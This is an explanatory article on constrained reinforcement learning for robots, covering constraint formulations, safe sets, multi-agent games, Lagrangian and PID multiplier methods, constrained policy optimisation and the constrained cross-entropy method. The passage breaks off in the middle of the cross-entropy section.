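# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: sampling-based search and dynamical games

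## What does it mean for a learning agent to satisfy a constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe (or constrained) reinforcement learning also requires that some other quantity, such as collisions, speed or energy use, stay within a limit while the agent pursues reward. This is harder when the agent learns by drawing candidate behaviours at random and ranking them, because it has to try bad candidates along with good ones. It is also harder when the agent shares a physical system with other decision-makers, because their choices help determine whether the quantity stays within its limit.

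Both settings depend on what "within a limit" means, and researchers use the phrase for requirements of very different strength.

### A robot with a goal and a budget

Take a wheeled robot that must cross a warehouse floor to its charging dock without entering a pedestrian walkway. Its *state* x is its position and velocity, and its *action* u is the acceleration that its motors apply. Control engineers describe the motion as a dynamical system, which Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write as

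$$\dot{x} = f(x, u),$$

where f gives the rate at which the state changes. For a robot that decides at fixed ticks of a clock, the same law takes the form x′ = f(x, u), with x′ the state at the next tick. If the wheels sometimes slip, f gives way to a probability distribution over next states. The model is then a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

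A *policy* π maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The robot runs its policy for an episode of H steps and receives a reward r at each step, perhaps −1 for every step on the way and +100 on arrival. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode. The *cost* c is a separate signal that equals 1 for each step the robot spends in the walkway and 0 otherwise, and C is its total over the episode. The *budget* d is the most cost the designer will tolerate.

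With these pieces comes the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The symbol E stands for the average over any randomness in the starting state, the slipping of the wheels and the policy. A policy that satisfies the inequality is called *feasible*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this form is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the tools for one also work for the other.

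Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a step in the walkway at t = 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as a step at the start, even though the danger to the pedestrian is the same.

The best policy for a CMDP often has to be random. Suppose that the robot's short route takes it through the walkway for 20 steps, a slower detour avoids the walkway, and the budget is 10. The robot gets the highest return within the budget by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose its route. The expected cost is then exactly 10, although each episode has a cost of either 20 or 0.

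### Four strengths of constraint

The first of the four is the CMDP inequality, a constraint *on average over episodes*, E[C] ≤ d. It does not limit the cost of any single episode. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, and that within an episode low early costs can offset high later ones. A policy may therefore behave unacceptably after some histories even though its expected total cost from the start is within the limit. They instead bound the expected cost of every continuation, from any point the agent might reach. This stops low early costs from offsetting high later ones, but the bound is still an average over what happens next.

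A constraint *with a stated probability*, or chance constraint, limits how often episodes go over budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\,C \le d\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes must stay within the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version for collisions, in which the whole trajectory must stay among the permitted states with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that an average constraint with a suitable cost function can imply the chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. In the walkway example, the probability of entering the walkway is never more than the expected number of steps spent in it, so an average budget of 0.05 steps guarantees that at least 95% of episodes avoid it. But a robot that enters in 5% of episodes and stays for 100 steps each time also meets the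 chance constraint, even though its expected count is 5 steps, a hundred times that budget.

A chance constraint also doesn't limit the size of a violation. Once an episode has gone over budget, further cost in that episode doesn't affect whether the policy satisfies the constraint. McMahan and Zhu (2023) use this in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to build cases in which the optimal chance-constrained policy exceeds the budget by an arbitrarily large amount.

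Their own proposal is the *anytime* constraint, under which accumulated cost must never exceed the budget at any moment, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le d \;\text{ for every } k \le H\Big] = 1.$$

McMahan and Zhu use fuel as an example. Driving has a positive cost, refuelling has a negative cost, and the budget is the tank's capacity. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station, where it would take on 40. Its net cost for the trip is 20, which is within the budget of 50, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

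To keep an anytime constraint without giving up all the reward, the agent has to remember what it has spent. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step construction, the first step costs either d or nothing, each with probability one half, whatever the agent does. The second step offers a large reward at a further cost of d. An agent without memory that accepts the offer half the time has an expected cost of d/2 + d/2 = d, so the average constraint holds, yet it spends 2d in a quarter of its episodes. An agent that looks back and accepts only after a free first step never spends more than d, and it earns the same expected reward. Without memory, the only way to respect the anytime constraint is to refuse every time and earn nothing. (The memory does not make the general problem easy: finding an optimal policy under anytime constraints is NP-hard.)

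The fourth kind of constraint is *state-wise*. It does not add anything up. At every step of every trajectory, the cost at that step must be within a limit w:

$$c(x_t,u_t) \le w \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every trajectory that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only above a stable surface. Letting go in mid-air violates this constraint, however well the robot behaved over the previous thousand steps.

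Wachi and colleagues show how to convert an anytime constraint into a state-wise one by adding the remaining budget to the state and requiring that no step cost more than what is left. For non-negative costs and a limit of zero, the average, anytime and state-wise forms coincide, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The chance constraint still differs, since it tolerates violations in a fraction δ of episodes. When the limit is above zero, the other three forms can also differ in how they allow the cost to be spread.

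### The same average, two different policies

Suppose the budget is 10 steps in the walkway. Under policy A, the agent takes no steps there in 90% of episodes and 100 steps in the other 10%. Under policy B, it takes exactly 10 steps there in every episode. Both policies have an expected cost of 10.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 10 | met exactly (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10) | met exactly |
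| Cost at most 10 with probability 95% | fails (probability 90%) | met |
| Running total never above 10 | fails in one episode in ten | met |
| Never in the walkway at any step | fails | fails |

A learning algorithm that receives only the average has no basis for choosing B over A. A short test would not reliably expose A either, because A has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of completing twenty independent trial episodes without a violation.

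*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this spread in an experiment on a tiny MDP, where going left adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the accumulation. If damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with a damage of exactly 5. If only the average damage is limited, to c, the optimal policy in the paper's comparison goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes take more than 5 units of damage ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33). The expected return is 5 in both cases. In this MDP, the looser constraint makes damage more variable without increasing expected reward, but one should not expect the same in harder tasks. Wachi and colleagues observe that probability-one formulations usually yield somewhat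 less reward.

### Safe sets and invariant sets

A state-wise constraint specifies which states are permitted. These states form the *safe set* S. The constraint requires x_t ∈ S for every t, so it is not enough to check that the present state is in S.

Suppose that the robot is heading straight for the walkway, has no room to steer round it, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, which is 2.25 m at 3 m/s. If it is moving at that speed 1 m from the edge, it is in a permitted state but can't avoid entering the walkway. At 2 m/s it would need exactly 1 m, so it could stop just in time. The states from which the robot can stay out of the walkway are therefore those in which its distance to the edge is at least v²/4.

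Those states form an *invariant set*, meaning a set I inside S such that from every state in I, some available action leads to a next state that is also in I. A robot that starts in I and always picks such an action can stay there forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls the largest invariant set the "viability kernel". By that paper's definition, a robot that starts in S but outside the viability kernel cannot avoid entering the forbidden region in finite time.

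In principle, one can compute the largest invariant set by elimination. The procedure starts with S and removes every state from which no action leads back into S. Some of the remaining states could stay in S only by moving to a state that was just removed, so the procedure removes those too, and repeats. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that these shrinking sets converge to the largest invariant subset of S. However, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods for constructing and verifying invariant sets scale poorly with the number of state variables and often produce overly cautious behaviour.

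A robot may be able to satisfy the constraints from a state where its policy would violate them. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set from each policy's feasible set, which is the set of states from which that policy satisfies the constraints. A policy that brakes late has a smaller feasible set than one that brakes early on the same robot and floor.

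### The final policy and the policies before it

Everything so far concerns a single fixed policy. Learning produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and the robot may have to run each one to find out how good it is. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the last policy must be feasible, from safety during training, where every policy in the sequence must be. Among the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues survey, those for average budgets mostly aim to make the final policy safe, while those for step-by-step limits more often aim for safety during training as well.

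A sampling-based optimiser draws candidate policies or action sequences at random, scores each one, and shifts its sampling distribution towards those that scored best. It has to score poor candidates too, so it can violate the constraint during learning if it scores them on a real robot rather than in a simulator.

According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. For example, a robot that does not know what its brakes do can find out only by using them. Some methods therefore start from a model and confine every policy to a subset known to be safe, often with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Others start from one safe policy and widen the permitted range as data come in. Zhao and colleagues regard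 both approaches as more conservative than methods that require only the final policy to be safe. Learning from a fixed batch of old data avoids unsafe actions during training, because the agent takes no actions while it learns, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

A guarantee that applies during learning can have any of the four strengths, which makes it easy to misread. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, then with high probability every later policy over a given number of updates violates its constraint by at most a small margin. The margin shrinks as the robot collects more trial runs per update, down to a floor set by the bias of the estimates. If the constraint is "collide in at most 5% of episodes", the theorem limits how far each intermediate policy can exceed 5%, but it does not rule out collisions in training. They acknowledge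 that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone do not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

### Sharing the system with other players

When a second robot shares the floor, the next state depends on both actions, x′ = f(x, u₁, u₂), and each robot has its own return, J₁ or J₂, that depends on both policies. This is a *dynamical game*, and the decision-makers are its players. It is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss, J₁ + J₂ = 0, as when one robot chases and the other flees. Otherwise it is *general-sum*. For example, two delivery robots may compete for the same doorway, but a crash would lower both of their returns.

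In a game, a player's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual notion of a solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies (π₁\*, π₂\*) from which neither player gains by changing only its own:

$$J_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \ge J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*) \;\text{ for all } \pi_1, \qquad J_2(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \ge J_2(\pi_1^*,\pi_2) \;\text{ for all } \pi_2.$$

Suppose a robot that goes first through the doorway earns 2 and one that waits for it earns 1. If both wait, both earn 0, and if both go, they crash and each loses 10. "The first goes, the second waits" is an equilibrium, because the first would drop to 0 by waiting and the second to −10 by going. The reverse arrangement is an equilibrium for the same reason. If each robot follows the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium policy there also secures the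 best return the player can guarantee against any opponent, which it need not do in a general-sum game like this one.

One player's actions can also leave another unable to satisfy its own constraint. Suppose the first robot must stay at least 1 m from the second. If it is in a dead-end aisle and the second robot drives in, the first has no permitted move left. An invariant set must therefore contain only states from which the first robot has an action that keeps the next state in the set *whatever the second robot does*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such actions in the same way for an adversarial disturbance. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes, the largest invariant set corresponds to the winning region of a safety game, which is the set of states from which the defending player can keep satisfying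 the constraint forever.

That region can be much smaller than the one for a robot alone, and it can be empty. On an open floor, a faster robot trying to close the distance will eventually succeed, and no policy the slower robot learns can maintain the 1 m limit. If the faster robot reliably brakes in time, the slower one can again keep the limit from some states, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the faster robot's policy.

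## Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward?

The quickest way to discourage a robot from entering the walkway is to penalize it for doing so. The designer picks a number λ, replaces the reward r with r − λc, and runs any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the new reward. This method doesn't use the budget d, so the designer has to hope that the chosen λ produces a policy that stays within d.

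### A fixed price

In the earlier example of the robot's two routes, suppose the average cost budget is 5. Route A, through the walkway, gives a return of 10 at a cost of 20. Route B, the detour, gives a return of 6 at a cost of 0. If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 20p, so the budget allows p up to 1/4. The best feasible policy therefore takes route A a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 7.

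Under a penalty of λ, route A is worth 10 − 20λ and route B is worth 6. If λ is below 0.2, the best policy always takes A, at four times the budgeted cost, and if λ is above 0.2, it always takes B and earns one unit less return than the budget allows. At exactly 0.2, both routes and every mixture of them have the same penalised reward, so maximising it does not single out the policy that takes A a quarter of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the optimal constrained policy.

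The outcome can change just as abruptly in larger problems. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but left the safe region very often, while with a coefficient of 5 it rarely left but never learned to earn any reward.

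A fixed penalty is still the right tool for some problems. Suppose that each unit of cost in the two-route example does 0.1 units of real harm, measured on the same scale as the reward, as might be the case for electricity with a known price. Route A is then worth 8 and route B is worth 6, so the robot should always take A. The optimal policy under the budget is worth only 7 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.5, so imposing the budget would be a mistake. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) remark in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that practical settings often allow some violations in exchange for reward, for instance when the limit already includes a safety margin.

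Penalties are also simple. They work with any existing algorithm, and the objective stays the same throughout training. If the budget in the example were zero, any λ above 0.2 would give the correct answer, although a very large one might stall learning, as the coefficient of 5 did. Penalties are harder to use when the designer knows the limit but not what weight to give the penalty. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue that tuning the weights can then be as hard as solving the learning problem, because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the resulting policy.

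### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method searches for the price during training. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost. The constrained problem is then equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda), \qquad L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy π to make L large and the other chooses the Lagrange multiplier λ to make it small. If the policy is over budget, the second player can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). The first player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

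In practice, an algorithm alternates between the two players. It improves the policy on the reward r − λc, measures the average cost C̄ of recent episodes, and updates the multiplier with step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations that rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy becomes conservative.

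This alternation solves the game with the order of play reversed. The algorithm searches for the best policy for each λ and, over time, for the λ at which that best value is smallest. The result, min over λ of max over π, is the *dual* value. It is always at least as large as the true optimum, and the difference between them is the *duality gap*. In the two-route example, the best value for a given λ is max(10 − 20λ, 6) + 5λ, which falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7 at λ = 0.2 and then rises again. The dual value is therefore 7, the same as the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best feasible return would be 6 and the gap would be 1.

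Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs in general, under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. The policy must be free to choose any probability distribution over actions in each state. And some policy must satisfy the constraints with room to spare, which is known as *Slater's condition*. (A budget of zero fails this last test when costs are non-negative, because no policy can spend less than nothing.)

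The result is not obvious, since return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state–action pair. Return and cost are linear in these shares, and the set of achievable shares is convex, so every point on the line between two policies' returns and costs is the return and cost of some policy. In the example, that policy mixes A and B. Fixed weights and constraints therefore trace out the same frontier of trade-offs between return and cost, which is the best theoretical argument for penalties.

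For neural network policies, the result holds only approximately. If the network can match any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times ε/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies ε by 100 in the bound. They also caution that commonly used networks often output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that goes left one quarter of the time and right three quarters of the time. The duality gap can also be positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a case and shows that the gap returns to zero when the uncertainty is removed. Duality can also fail with several agents, which a later section covers.

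### Why the multiplier cycles

A zero gap means that the right price exists. It doesn't mean that alternating updates will arrive at the right policy. Take η = 0.01, start the multiplier at 0.16, and let the policy respond perfectly each time:

| Multiplier | Best route | Cost minus budget | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | A | +15 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | B | −5 | 0.26 |
| 0.26 | B | −5 | 0.21 |
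| 0.21 | B | −5 | 0.16 |

The cycle then repeats forever. In each cycle, the robot takes route A in one of four rounds, so its average return is 7 and its average cost is 5, which is optimal. But none of the four policies is optimal on its own, and the one that takes route A has a cost of 20 every time. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still switches between A and B.

Most classical convergence theorems for these methods concern this average, or *mixture policy*, which picks one of the training policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires storing every policy and that its constraint guarantee holds only on average over the draw. In the example, a designer who draws one policy to deploy has a one in four chance of getting a robot that always takes the walkway.

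A neural network policy changes gradually, so its cycle looks more like a wave. If p follows the gradient of L in the two-route example, then dp/dt = 4 − 20λ, while the multiplier follows dλ/dt = K_I(20p − 5), where K_I plays the role of η. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{p} + 400\,K_I\,\big(p - \tfrac14\big) = 0,$$

as long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays positive. This is the equation of a spring without friction. When the cost is at its peak the multiplier is still rising, and it reaches its own peak a quarter of a cycle later, when the cost is already back down to the budget. Stooke and colleagues saw this 90-degree lag in training curves for a simulated four-legged robot. They reported oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots with hazards.

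### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues recognised the standard update as *integral control*, which responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers usually add two further terms to such a controller, a proportional term that responds to the present error and a derivative term that responds to its rate of change. The resulting PID rule computes, at update k,

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\max(0,\,\bar{C}_k - \bar{C}_{k-1})\big),$$

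where Δ_k = C̄_k − d is the present excess cost and I_k is its running total, kept at zero or above. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary method. In the spring equation, the proportional term contributes 400 K_P ṗ, which acts as friction, so the oscillation dies out. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is increasing, even if it is still under budget. The integral term has to stay, because without it a constant violation could persist at the end of training.

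A larger K_I also removed the oscillation in their experiments, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns fell. Proportional control kept the cost steady over a wide range of settings without this drop in returns.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian baseline, even after considerable tuning. Even with a steadier average, individual episodes can have much higher safety costs. In one driving task in the paper, the PID method had a mean safety cost of 13.7 during training, but a tenth of episodes had a cost of 48 or more.

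More recent work still refines the controller, so oscillation evidently remains a practical problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The evidence so far comes only from simulation.

Another remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian*, subtracts a quadratic term (ρ/2)(J_C − d)² when the constraint is active. At λ = 0.2, the objective in the two-route example becomes 7 − (ρ/2)(20p − 5)², which peaks only at p = 1/4, so the tie disappears. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that, with this term, the multipliers were steadier and policies reached the safety threshold sooner.

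State-wise constraints require a multiplier that varies from state to state, usually the output of a second neural network. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network worsens the oscillation, partly because it generalises from hazards to nearby safe states and penalises those too. That paper also uses a quadratic term to stabilise training.

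### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the previous update. Each multiplier is computed for a small step whose effect on the cost CPO can predict.

1. Run the current policy, with parameters θ_k, and estimate the gradient g of the return, the gradient b of the cost, and the present excess e = J_C(π_k) − d.
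2. Find the step s = θ − θ_k that solves

$$\max_{s}\; g^{\top}s \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}s \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, s^{\top} H s \le \delta.$$

3. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.
4. If step 2 has no solution, take a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

The first constraint is a straight-line approximation to the budget. The second defines the *trust region*, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. H measures how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters, and δ is the largest average change allowed (in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are).

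Achiam and colleagues proved that the idealised update, before the straight-line approximation, satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε_C is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. CPO therefore limits how far each new policy can violate the constraint, which the ordinary Lagrangian method does not. But the allowed violation can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 ε_C. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07.

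The theorem also assumes exact expectations, but the algorithm estimates them from samples. Suppose the budget is 5 and the true expected cost is 6, but a lucky batch of episodes averages 4. CPO then has an apparent slack of 1 and may take a step that raises the cost further. Step 3 does not catch the mistake because it relies on estimates from the same batch. Achiam and colleagues include the recovery step because approximation errors can produce an infeasible policy. They also tighten the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes the same weakness in its own trust-region method, where even a recovery step can violate the original constraints. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's approximations and trust region.

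In the 2017 experiments, CPO held the cost close to its limit through most of training, while an ordinary Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. With the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly satisfied its constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the constraint then rose faster than the update rule could increase the actual multiplier, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could reduce the return substantially. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

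### What recent theory says about the last policy

Since designers usually deploy the final policy, theorists have turned from the average to the *last iterate*. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as guaranteeing last-iterate convergence under several constraints, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states and actions. The earlier results it surveys often don't meet this goal, for example because they cover only a single constraint.

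The usual approach is to add a small reward for randomness, τ times the entropy of the policy. In the two-route example, the best response to λ is then no longer all A or all B. The policy takes route A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4-20\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which changes smoothly with λ. With τ = 1, η = 0.01 and the same starting point as before, the multiplier goes 0.16, 0.248, 0.253, 0.255 and settles there, with p at one quarter. The final policy is itself the optimal mixture. In general, the entropy term makes the policy slightly suboptimal, by an amount that shrinks with τ.

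Lu and colleagues prove a last-iterate guarantee of this kind for several constraints, with entropy in the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. They do not need the common assumption that the starting distribution covers every state. They bound the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reduce both the lost return and the constraint violation to order ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the policy problem almost exactly before each multiplier update, so halving the error takes about 4 times as many evaluations. With only one policy update per multiplier update, which is closer to common practice, the bound grows as 1/ε⁵ (about 32 times as many), or as 1/ε^3.5 (about 11 times as many) if the first policy is already close to the best response to the initial multiplier. An earlier bound without the coverage assumption,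 for finite horizons, grew as 1/ε¹⁰.

They tested the method on small problems and left large control tasks to future work. One problem, much like the two-route example, is a two-armed bandit whose optimal policy plays one arm 30% of the time. A standard method oscillates on it, while theirs converges. The others are grid worlds with 21 and 25 states.

None of this protects the robot while it learns. In the theorems of Lu and colleagues, the multiplier starts at zero, and in the 1/ε⁵ version its step size shrinks as ε⁴, so early policies are barely penalized for violations. The faster 1/ε^3.5 version begins with the best response to a multiplier of zero, which is a policy trained on reward (and entropy) alone. The warehouse robot would therefore start by learning to drive through the walkway. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues does cover intermediate policies, but only if the first one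 is feasible.

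## How does the constrained cross-entropy method work, and what has been proved about it?

The methods in the previous section turn the constraint into a weighted penalty on cost, and most of their difficulties come from finding the right weight. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) presents an algorithm that draws many policies at random, estimates the return and cost of each, and compares the cost directly with the budget, so it needs no penalty weight.

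In the two-route example, where p is the probability of taking the walkway route and the budget is 5, a policy with p = 0.4 has a cost of 8, which is over budget. Policies with p = 0.1 and p = 0.24 are both within budget, and p = 0.24 has a higher reward. Comparisons like these move the search towards p = 1/4, the best feasible policy, without a multiplier to tune.

### Sample, rank, refit

The algorithm extends the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), originally a technique for estimating the probabilities of rare events. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and we want to estimate the probability that X is at least 4. Plain sampling would produce such a value only about once in 30,000 draws. *Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution that makes large values common, and corrects for the change by weighting each draw by the ratio of the original density to the new one.

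The ideal new distribution is the old one restricted to values of at least 4, but writing down its density requires knowing the probability being estimated. CEM therefore picks the member of a convenient family that is closest to the ideal distribution in cross-entropy (or, equivalently here, in KL divergence). If the family is the Gaussians, the closest member has the same mean and variance as the ideal distribution. In this example, its mean is about 4.2.

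The same idea can be used for optimisation by treating "this candidate scores among the best" as the rare event. Each iteration draws n candidates, scores them, keeps the best fraction ρ as *elites*, and refits the distribution to them. Good candidates become more common in the next batch, so a candidate needs a higher score to be among its elites. The method uses no gradients, so the score doesn't have to be differentiable or even continuous.

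Before Wen and Topcu, there were two obvious ways to add constraints to CEM. Rubinstein and his co-authors, who applied CEM to continuous problems, list acceptance–rejection, which discards infeasible candidates, and penalty functions. Some motion planners also discarded every trajectory that broke a constraint. But if all the candidates in a batch are infeasible, discarding them leaves nothing to refit the sampling distribution to. A penalty avoids this problem, but the user must again choose how large to make it.

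### Ranking by cost, then by return

Wen and Topcu instead change the ranking. Let θ be the adjustable parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. G(θ) is the policy's expected return and H(θ) its expected cost (H no longer stands for the length of an episode). Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw n parameter vectors θ₁, …, θₙ from the sampling distribution.
2. Run each policy and estimate its G and H.
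3. Sort the policies by cost and find the k-th lowest cost, where k is ρn rounded up.
4. If that cost is over budget, take the k cheapest policies as elites. If it is within budget, set aside the infeasible policies and take the k remaining ones with the highest return.
5. Refit the distribution to the elites, weighting each by its return G.

(The published pseudocode prints the inequality in step 4 the wrong way round, as H ≥ d, but the text and the formulas make the intention clear.)

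Here are two batches of ten policies, with three elites and a budget of 5:

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch: cost | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| First batch: return | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Second batch: cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Second batch: return | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 13 |

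In the first batch the third-lowest cost is 7, which is over budget. The elites are therefore policies 1, 2 and 3, even though they have the lowest returns in the batch. In the second batch the third-lowest cost is 3, which is within budget, so the algorithm ranks the five feasible policies by return. Their returns are 3, 9, 4, 8 and 6, and the elites are those with 9, 8 and 6. The policy with a return of 14 is not an elite because it costs 12.

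If the policies in the first batch were scored with a penalty, as return minus half the cost, the three highest-scoring policies would instead be those with costs of 9, 12 and 14, all over budget.

The change from one ranking to the other is gradual. If exactly three policies in a batch are feasible, both rankings select those three as elites, because they have the lowest constraint costs and are also the three best feasible policies.

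Wen and Topcu constrain the average of a cost that can be any function of the whole trajectory, not just a sum over time steps. If the function is 1 when an episode goes over budget and 0 otherwise, the constraint H ≤ 0.05 is the chance constraint described earlier, with δ = 0.05. If the function is instead the episode's total cost, the constraint limits only the average total, and the ranking does not make it any stronger.

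### The update and the surrogate objective

For a Gaussian sampling distribution, the refit works with the averages of θ and θ². Suppose that one of the parameters is the clearance, in metres, that the robot tries to keep from the walkway. Suppose too that the elites of the first batch have clearances of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. With their returns of 2, 3 and 5 as weights, the average clearance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{2(3.0) + 3(2.5) + 5(2.0)}{2 + 3 + 5} = 2.35,$$

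compared with 2.5 without weights. The weighted average of the squares is 5.675. So return has some influence even when the algorithm selects elites by cost alone.

The algorithm then moves only part of the way, by a step size α. If the old distribution had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its average square was 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. With α = 1/2, the new mean is (2.35 + 1.5)/2 = 1.925 and the new average square is (5.675 + 3.25)/2 = 4.4625. The new standard deviation is therefore √(4.4625 − 1.925²) ≈ 0.87, which leaves room for exploration. (The full update also replaces a small, vanishing share of the old averages with averages over the current batch.)

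Many later implementations leave out the return weights. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both fit an ordinary Gaussian to the elites. The convergence theorems below are for the weighted version.

Wen and Topcu derive the update from a surrogate objective, which replaces the original problem of finding one best policy. For a sampling distribution f_v with parameters v, it is

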